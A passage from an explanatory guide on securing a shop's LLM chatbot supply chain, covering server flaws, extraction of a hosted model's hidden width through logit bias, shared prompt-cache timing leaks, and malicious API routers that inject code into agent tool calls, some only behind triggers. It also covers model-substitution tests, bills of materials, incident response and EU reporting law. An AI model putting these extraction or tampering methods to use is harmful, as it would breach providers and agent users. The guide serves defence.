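Patching comes last because the earlier steps also protect against flaws that have no fix yet. Those steps can be quick, whereas a new version of a model server often needs testing with the model. The exception is a service that must stay open to the public, which the team should patch immediately.

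Two recent flaws show how much isolation can help. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in the optional part of llama.cpp that divides a model among several machines. The flaw could let anyone who reached port 50052 run code. The fix, build b12658, came out on 24 November 2026, only two days before the public announcement, so most operators probably hadn't installed it by then. A team that had closed the port to outsiders had more time to update. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no known attacks.

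The other flaw affects vLLM when it runs Nemotron-VL, a family of models that read images. Ferris (2026) reports in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that an attacker without credentials could use up the server's memory in versions 0.10.2 to 0.24. Closing the port helps less here if the shop's website passes customers' images to the server, because an attacker can send an image through the website.

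If step 1 finds a service that strangers could have used to run code, the team should assume someone has done so. Closing the port or installing a patch doesn't remove a backdoor an attacker has already left, so the team should save the logs, then replace the keys and rebuild the machine.

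## Calling hosted model APIs

The team can isolate and patch its own servers, but not the hosted model that answers the chatbot's hardest questions. The team has to trust that the answer comes from the advertised model, that nobody alters the request or the reply on the way, and that other customers learn nothing about what it sent. The provider wants to sell answers while keeping the model secret, so it relies on callers being unable to work out the model's internals from those answers.

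### Working out a model's width from its scores

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted part of a hosted model's internals using only requests that the API allowed. The API's design was flawed because two useful options, when combined, revealed information the provider wanted to hide.

A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list, known as the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

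A tiny model could have a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its last layer sets token A's score to the first hidden number, B's to the second, C's to their sum, and D's to twice the first minus the second.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A caller who sees only the scores can notice that the third row equals the first plus twice the second. Any further prompt will also produce a combination of the first two rows. The rank of a table is the number of rows that are not combinations of the others, so the rank here is 2, the same as the width. In general, if W contains the last layer's weights and H the hidden states for many prompts, the scores are:

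`Q = W·H, so rank(Q) ≤ h`

Once the caller has sent more than h varied prompts, where h is the model's width, the rank normally equals h. Rounding in real models keeps the rows from being exact combinations of one another, so the researchers looked for the point where additional rows added only tiny errors. For five of six open models, their estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

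OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Log probabilities are scores shifted by the same amount for every token. The API also let callers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, so a caller could push an unlikely token into the top five, read its value and subtract the bias. If a token with a bias of 10 scores 8 above the normal favourite, its real score is 2 below. Each request revealed four tokens' scores.

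| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had permitted the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The copied layers matched the real ones apart from a mathematical transformation that the attacker couldn't undo. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, and both companies changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

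As a defence, a provider could forbid requests that use both log probabilities and token bias. This makes the attack roughly ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because a caller can still raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, then work out the token's score from the bias required. Removing the bias option would stop this attack, but developers use that option to control what a model writes.

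The width is a clue to a model's total size. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in an attacker recovering the last layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper ones. The attack would reveal nothing new about the model on the shop's Qwen server, since Qwen's width is in its public configuration file. A year later, another group used response times to learn an undisclosed detail of an OpenAI model's design.

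### Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

Many providers cache prompts. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the server reuses its earlier calculations for that text, and the first token of the answer usually arrives sooner. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt and infer from a fast first token that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

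Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for this with accounts they controlled:

1. From one account, send a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times in case the provider has several servers with separate caches.
2. From another account, send a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and time the first token.
3. Send a completely new random prompt and time that too.
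4. Collect 250 timings of each kind in random order, and compare the two groups.

The researchers compared the groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap, at any waiting time, between the shares of prompts in each group that had produced a token by then. If 80% of the possible cache hits but only 40% of the new prompts had produced a token within 0.4 seconds, the gap is 40 percentage points. They reported caching only if the largest gap was one that would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests, which takes roughly 27 points with 250 timings in each group. Each test cost at most about $8.

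Tests in September and October 2024 detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, the cache was shared only within an organisation, as OpenAI and Anthropic had documented.

Gu and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The server reused its calculations for the beginning of a prompt when the ending changed, which is possible only if the calculation for each token does not depend on later tokens.

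A negative result from this test is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek's API reported that it was using a cache, yet the timings showed no difference.

The leak lets an attacker confirm a guess, but recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time and failed because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra matching token. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating the measurement may only detect the attacker's own earlier request. They thought an attack might be easier if the attacker already knew the prompt's template and had to guess only a few private details. Many chatbots use prompts of this kind.

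A separate cache for each customer prevents leaks between customers. It slows responses only slightly, because different customers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. A provider can also delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones, which still saves computing power but doesn't give customers faster answers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the problem, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model.

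Routers, services that forward requests for many models to their providers, can undo this protection. One router, OpenRouter, uses its own account with each provider by default, so the provider sees all of OpenRouter's users as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. Direct requests from different accounts never shared a cache. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported cached text for every cross-account request that returned a count, and the timings at Fireworks clearly showed sharing. At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests through OpenRouter hit another user's cache. This is far below Fahey's 50% threshold for detection, but two random prompts should never match.

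The sharing stopped when users gave OpenRouter their own provider keys, an option it calls "bring your own key". A team that needs to send private text through OpenRouter can use this option, though OpenRouter still reads everything.

### Routers that read and change traffic

A router has to read a request to forward it. The customer's program encrypts the request, and the router decrypts it, chooses a provider and encrypts it again. Anyone who controls the router can therefore copy keys and customer data or change the answer, even though the encryption on either side still works normally. Routers can also forward requests to other routers, and a customer sees only the router it configured.

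Agents that can run commands are the most exposed. If a router changes one letter of a package's name in a tool call, the agent may install a lookalike package from the usual registry.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for such attacks on 28 paid routers, bought mostly through online marketplaces, and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the team ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and carried out every tool call that came back. They also sent working credentials as bait to see whether anyone would use them.

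| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with a trigger behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking a person, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. A short trial would have found nothing wrong with either. There may also have been other triggers that the researchers never set off.

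An honest router can also forward traffic to a dishonest operator. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured decoy routers, and other people's routers began sending traffic through them. The decoys received 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without approval, so whoever controlled a decoy could have run code on the user's machine.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies from 20 commercial routers selling access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they sent only single, harmless requests and never ran a tool, so they would have missed an attack triggered only by agent use. They also chose services with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, whereas most of the routers Liu and colleagues tested came from Chinese-language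 marketplaces and communities.

Wu and colleagues did find other discrepancies. Four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls to requests that had switched tools off, and a fifth returned web searches when the request had offered no tools. The official APIs never did this, and the routers didn't repeat it in a second round 11 to 18 days later. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question that the official API counted as 36 tokens, three routers reported more than 4,400. The routers may have added hidden instructions or inflated the count. Only one of the five let the researchers check its account balance, and it charged for the extra tokens.

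A team can put a check between the model's reply and the tool. The strictest check Liu and colleagues tried allowed downloads only from approved websites and installations only of approved packages. According to Crosley, it blocked every simple attack in their simulations and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew the rules got past it every time, for instance by placing the malicious file on an approved website. A tool that flagged unusual commands caught 89% of the simple attacks, with 6.7% false alarms.

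These checks can't establish that the model wrote the tool call. For that, the provider would have to sign its reply so that the agent could verify the signature before acting. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that did this for tool calls. A signature also wouldn't stop a router from stealing credentials, because the router reads them before the provider receives the request.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router's forwarding code in a sealed area of the processor that the router's operator cannot look into. The customer's program checks which code is running there before sending anything. This would address both theft and tampering, but only with routers that adopt it.

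Until then, the shop's team should call providers directly where it can. Running a router such as LiteLLM on its own servers avoids sending requests through strangers' servers, but it puts many API keys in one place. Until a fix in August 2026, any logged-in LiteLLM user could make the router send those keys to an address of their choice.

### Signs that another model is answering

A reseller can increase its profit by advertising an expensive model and running a cheaper one. The model name in the reply doesn't show which model ran, because the reseller's software fills it in. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either, because the reseller can dictate the answer with a hidden instruction.

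*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models in countries where the providers don't. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three popular ones in depth. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares characteristic answers with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers. The three services were chosen partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14, and failing a fingerprint test doesn't prove intent to deceive.

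*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports substituted models, incorrect charges and models that forgot earlier parts of a conversation among ten commercial routers. A router can save money by silently dropping old messages. To test for this, Lin and colleagues state a preference early in a 25-turn conversation, change it halfway through and ask for it at the end. The shop's team can run the same conversation directly with the provider to see whether the model also forgets without the router.

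### Comparing outputs with an open model

If the shop pays a company to run a large Qwen model, the team can compare the company's answers with those from Alibaba's published weights. Individual answers vary, so the team has to compare many. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question of whether two sets of texts come from the same source:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and fix the settings, including the temperature, which controls how much answers vary.
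2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the API and ten from a trusted copy of the model.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where the two texts have the same token or character.
4. Calculate the average similarity within each set and between the sets.
5. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate, to find out how large a difference chance alone produces.

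The measure of difference, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

`MMD = (similarity within the API's answers) + (similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (similarity between them)`

Suppose two API answers match in 22 positions on average, two reference answers match in 20, and an API answer and a reference answer match in 15. The result is 22 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 12. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

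Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5% in their simulations. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models (watermarking adds a hidden statistical mark to a model's text). It did much worse when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected a swap to a completely different model, except within the Llama family, where it caught about three swaps in four.

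They then tested 31 Llama offerings from nine companies in the summer of 2024, with a 1% false-alarm rate, and flagged 11 as differing from Meta's weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. A flag isn't proof of fraud, because quantization, a different temperature or a software error can also cause one. But some flagged versions differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would.

Later researchers had less success with the method. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Two honest copies of the same model could also differ greatly because providers use different software. The team should therefore try the test on its own prompts first, using two ordinary copies of the model and one it quantized itself.

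Another method, the rank-based uniformity test, needs only one API answer per prompt. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester generates about 100 answers with a local copy of the model and ranks the API's answer among them by the probability the local model assigns to its tokens. If the API runs the same model, every rank is equally likely over many prompts. Sending each prompt only once also makes the test look more like normal traffic.

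### Testing a model nobody else can run

The weights of Claude and GPT models are secret, so a reseller's version can only be compared with the official API. For each model, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the router and five times through the official API, then compared the numbers of correct answers.

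Seven of the ten cheaper routers gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the study doesn't establish that low prices predict poor service. In the second round, 7 of 35 router-model combinations changed between passing and failing. One router that had passed at first later gave inconsistent answers to a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature. Some were correct, but others wrongly stated that the prize had not yet been awarded. The router may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

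A router that runs the right model could still give wrong answers and fail the test if it adds its own instructions. In an early trial, removing one instruction about refusals coincided with a rise in Opus's correct answers from 6 of 40 to 20 of 40.

Wu and colleagues measured what the test would miss by mixing official answers with answers from cheaper models and running the test 1,000 times on each mixture. The table shows how often the test flagged each one.

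| Share of answers replaced | Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 77.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A reseller could thus have answered a quarter of Astra requests with Luna and gone undetected in 96% of these tests. Real detection rates are probably even lower, because the researchers had picked the questions using the same cheap models' answers. The test raised no false alarms in 1,000 comparisons between official answers for either model, but these reused a small pool of answers, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher.

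A dishonest reseller can recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model, or wait until the customer stops testing before substituting another. It can also train a cheap model to imitate the fingerprint of an expensive one. The team can make these tactics harder by writing its own questions, mixing them with ordinary traffic and repeating them at irregular intervals.

With an official API, the team has no independent reference, but it can compare the model's new answers with its earlier ones. When it approves the model, it can save several answers to each of a few dozen typical customer questions, then ask the same questions again every week. A difference would show that something had changed, which is enough reason to rerun the chatbot's other tests.

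The shop cannot tell by comparing answers whether a provider or router keeps copies of customers' messages. It can limit what those copies would contain by removing names, addresses and order numbers from the text before sending it.

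## Keeping an inventory, responding to a compromise and meeting legal duties

The shop's chatbot depends on dozens of packages, a downloaded model and a hosted API. When someone discovers a flaw in one of them, the team has to find out quickly which of its machines, if any, use the affected version. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of every component in a system with its version and origin, makes that search much faster.

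### What a bill of materials records

The two main inventory formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both originally described ordinary software and now have fields for AI. CycloneDX can list packages, models, datasets and outside services. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe extending SPDX to cover datasets and the files produced by repeated rounds of training. They checked the new specification against regulations and six industry use cases, interviewed practitioners and tried it at a company.

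A short CycloneDX entry for the shop's model could look like this, with an invented and shortened commit hash:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "supplier": { "name": "Alibaba" },
  "name": "Qwen3-8B",
  "version": "4e1b07c9",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen3-8B@4e1b07c9",
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }]
}
```

The package URL, or `purl`, combines the hub, the publisher's account, the model's name and the pinned commit in one identifier. A fuller inventory entry adds each file's hash, the base model and the training datasets. For a hosted API, the team can record only the provider, the address and the advertised model name.

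### Matching entries to known flaws

A scanner looks up each component in a vulnerability database and checks whether its version is affected. If the list contains PyTorch 2.9.1, for example, the scanner reports CVE-2026-24747, which affects versions before 2.10.0.

Matching by name fails when developers copy code between projects, as SGLang's did from vLLM. It also fails when someone uploads a flagged model under a new name, though the team can still recognise the unchanged files by their hashes. Merging the model with another, for instance by averaging their weights, changes the hashes too, so the team has to rely on the new publisher to name both originals. The scanner also can't match a flaw that has no CVE or other public advisory.

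Scanners also report many flaws that don't affect the program. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, checked a set of alerts by hand and found that 92.0% were false, mostly because the program never used the vulnerable code. Analysing which functions the program calls removed 61.9% of the false alerts. If the analysis removed no real alerts, a list of 100 would shrink to about 35 false alerts and 8 real ones.

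A supplier can use a format called VEX to publish a statement that a flaw doesn't affect its product. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX only communicates this conclusion, so the supplier still has to do the analysis. A team shouldn't dismiss a malware alert just because its program never calls the package. The malicious LiteLLM releases, for example, could run whenever Python started.

### How accurate the lists are

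*Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared the output of four tools with lists that researchers had compiled by hand. It reports that, for Python projects, GitHub's tool found 57.3% of the real components, and only 33.7% of the components it listed were correct. The tool gave the right version for 21.6% of the components it found. If those averages held for a project with 100 dependencies, the tool would have the right name and version for only about 12.

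Results vary greatly between studies and programming languages. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) measured 66.6% version accuracy for gh-sbom, another GitHub tool, on a different set of Python projects. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the tool Syft covered 43.78% of JavaScript dependencies and 100% of Rust dependencies, while Trivy covered 32.71% and 83.85%.

Much of the inaccuracy comes from the file that a tool reads. A project file usually lists only direct dependencies and a range of acceptable versions, so the tool has to infer the rest. Zhou and colleagues tested 2,414 repositories in four languages and found that tools produced accurate, consistent lists when they read lock files instead. However, the researchers judged accuracy against the same lock files, so the test shows that the tools can read a lock file but doesn't show whether the lock file covers everything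 in the product.

*Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for counting only components that a package manager lists. The shop's team should therefore generate its inventory from its lock file, then add the model, the hosted API, any copied code and the system libraries in its container images. It should save a new inventory with every build, because the current one won't show what a server ran last month.

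### What is missing from lists for models

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool from OWASP, a non-profit software-security group, that also scores each list's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

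| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The score is a poor guide to how well a publisher documents a model. Twenty of the 100 points are for fields that make the file valid, such as its format and serial number, and the generator fills these in automatically. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The 0% score for intended use, however, probably reflects a limitation of the generator, since many model cards describe it. The study didn't check whether the information was true, so a field naming the wrong base model would still count as complete.

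The researchers generated all of these lists themselves, so the figures don't measure how many publishers or teams use them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited and attributes this to low awareness and immature tools. Its tool creates a signed list during training that records hashes of the data and details of the computing environment. A team could use the tool for models it trains itself, but not to reconstruct how Alibaba trained Qwen.

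### Security problems that developers report

Developers often discuss a problem publicly before it reaches a vulnerability database, if it ever does. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. A search for words such as "vulnerability" found about 1% of them, whereas a trained classifier labelled 312,868 (14%) as related to security. The researchers read and categorised a sample of 753 of these. They excluded about 13% of the discussions they drew for this sample because those were unrelated to security.

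They identified 32 types of problem and 24 types of solution. The table counts mentions, and one discussion can contain several.

| Area | Typical problem | Problems | Proposed solutions | Solutions per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | Incompatible versions, unsafe deserialization | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| Outside tools and services | Outdated packages, excessive permissions | 339 | 289 | 85 |
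| Model | Harmful output, manipulated prompts | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | Leaked or tampered data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

The study counted proposed solutions, including general advice and workarounds, and didn't check whether they worked, so it doesn't establish how often problems were fixed. Its categories also overlap. For example, it classed a report about image-scaling attacks as a model problem, but classed the developers' proposal to validate the input as a software solution. Still, the low numbers for models and data are consistent with how hard it is to repair weights that nobody can read line by line.

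Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about one in a thousand, mentioned a CVE. This exaggerates the gap in official records, because the study counted crashes from incompatible software as security issues, and most crashes don't qualify for a CVE. But the discussions can provide an early warning. In the Ultralytics attack, users reported on GitHub that the package on PyPI didn't match the source code. Besides running a scanner, the shop's team can subscribe to security notices and new issues for its most important dependencies.

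### Responding to a malicious package

Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of a package at 10:00. One of the shop's build servers installs it at 10:40, the registry removes it at 12:00, and the team reads about the attack at 15:00.

Installing a clean version at 15:05 would replace the package's files, but not remove a backdoor that the malware had put elsewhere on the machine. It would also leave the attacker with any keys the malware had copied, which work from other computers. The team should assume that the attacker has had everything on the server since 10:40, and work through these steps:

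1. **Find the affected machines.** Search saved bills of materials, lock files, build logs and container images for the bad version. Include laptops, editor plug-ins and temporary build machines that no longer exist. Search by version and hash as well as time, because a mirror or cache may have supplied the package after 12:00. Convert all times to one time zone first.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Disconnect each machine from the network but leave it switched on, since some malware exists only in memory. Copy the memory and disk, and save logs from cloud services before they expire. Store the copies where the affected machines' accounts can't change them.
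3. **Isolate everything connected to them.** Stop automatic builds and releases, and suspend the accounts that the machines used. Block the malware's known addresses across the whole network in case the search missed a machine.
4. **Replace every credential the malware could reach.** Start as soon as the first affected machine is offline, and work from a clean computer. Begin with administrator accounts that can create other keys, then replace cloud credentials, code-hosting and publishing tokens, SSH keys, database passwords and keys to hosted models. End open login sessions too. Revoke each old key and check that it no longer works, because attackers hijacked the Trivy scanner with credentials that were still valid after its developer had begun replacing them.
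5. **Rebuild.** Erase the machines, install the operating system from a trusted image, and restore packages from a lock file that predates the attack. Empty package caches and mirrors first. Rebuild any container image or release made on an affected machine, even if the image doesn't contain the package.
6. **Check whether anyone used the stolen keys.** Look for logins from unfamiliar places, new accounts or keys, changed release workflows, large database downloads and unexpected charges for hosted models. If the team revoked a key at 18:00, it should examine all its use since 10:40, a period of 7 hours 20 minutes. If the attacker used the key to create another account, the search has to continue for that account.
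7. **Notify the people affected.** Tell customers whose data the attacker may have taken, companies whose keys were on the machines, and anyone who received software built there. Start checking legal deadlines on the first day, because some expire before an investigation normally ends.

The team can practise by choosing a harmless package and a past two-hour window, then timing how long it takes to find every installation made during that window and replace one key. They may discover, before a real compromise, that nobody knows which machines hold a certain key.

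### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its reporting duties have applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, and incidents with a severe effect on a product's security. TechTarget says the second group includes incidents in which malicious code gets into a product. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that companies report through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware:

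- An early warning within 24 hours.
- A fuller notification within 72 hours, with an initial assessment.
- For an exploited vulnerability, a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

If the shop confirmed a reportable incident at 16:00 on Tuesday, it would have to send the early warning by 16:00 on Wednesday and the notification by 16:00 on Friday. This reporting duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies.

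A chatbot that exists only on the shop's website is probably outside the Act, which excludes websites that don't support a product's functions. If the shop also offers a phone app that relies on the chatbot, the Act may cover the app and the server behind it. The app could count as commercial even if it is free, because the shop uses it to sell goods. Whether or not the Act applies, EU data-protection law requires companies to report most thefts of personal data to a regulator, generally within 72 hours.

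From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a bill of materials covering at least a product's direct dependencies. This minimum would leave out the many indirect dependencies, so a team that wants to respond quickly should list those too. The reporting duty is already binding, but fines appear to start only in December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*.

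### Other binding rules and official advice

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to withstand attacks including data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. In July 2026 the EU postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws. An ordinary shopping chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk.

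Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the delay doesn't affect the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must already protect them and the computers they run on.

| Rule or guidance | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Yes, for manufacturers |
| EU AI Act, security of high-risk systems | Not yet |
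| EU AI Act, security of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, for their providers |
| US list of vulnerabilities under attack, from CISA | Yes for federal civilian agencies, advice for others |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from the US and allied governments | No |
| UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | No |
| China's 2021 rules on reporting vulnerabilities | Yes, for providers of network products |
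| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No |

The advice is often more specific than the law. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which US agencies published with allied governments in 2024, recommends verifying models with hashes and signatures and inspecting them in a separate environment before use. Every US state also requires companies by law to notify people whose personal data has been stolen.

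The UK's code is voluntary, but it is the basis for a technical standard from ETSI, a European standards body. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies the code to several examples, including a small retailer with a chatbot that tracks orders. In the guide, a machine-learning bill of materials covers models, datasets, parameters and training settings. A customer can make such advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

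China combines non-binding AI guidance with strict rules for software in general. Its 2021 rules give providers two days to report a vulnerability in their network products to the government, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The EU's reporting duty covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. Early reporting can help a government warn others, but it also gives officials details of unfixed flaws that they could use for spying.

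### Whether volunteers should have legal duties

The Cyber Resilience Act mostly exempts volunteers. OpenSSF's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Brief Guide for Open Source Software (OSS) Developers* says that people who contribute to others' projects, or publish their own code without trying to make money from it, don't need to worry about the Act. They can accept donations if they don't intend to make a profit. A company that sells an open-source product has all the duties of a manufacturer. Merely hosting packages, as PyPI does, doesn't make a site a supplier.

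The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to projects intended for commercial use. According to the European Commission, stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, but they don't face fines. ENISA says their reporting duty starts on 11 December 2027.

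The argument for applying legal duties to volunteers too is that their mistakes can harm as many people as a company's. A volunteer may be the only person who can revoke a stolen publishing token or release a fix, and users can't protect themselves from a compromise that the volunteer doesn't disclose. An exemption based on money also means that the maintainers of two equally popular packages can have different duties.

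Opponents reply that a legal duty doesn't give an unpaid person more time or skill. Many volunteers could avoid the duty by abandoning their packages, leaving users with no fixes. According to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*, open-source organisations warned that the EU's original proposal would have a "chilling effect" on development. The XZ Utils attack also suggests that extra work can reduce security. The project's maintainer had said publicly that he had little time for it, which helped Jia Tan gain influence by offering to share the work.

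The case against is stronger for reporting deadlines and paperwork. Companies that build products from free packages earn money from those packages, know how they use them and can pay for reviews or repairs. The Act therefore makes manufacturers responsible for the components they include. It also allows for voluntary security attestations of open-source software, which those manufacturers can fund.

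When a popular package has neither a commercial owner nor a steward, nobody who runs the project has to report a compromise. Even without a law, package registries can reduce the risk by setting requirements that take volunteers little effort. PyPI, for example, has required two-factor authentication for every account since 2024.
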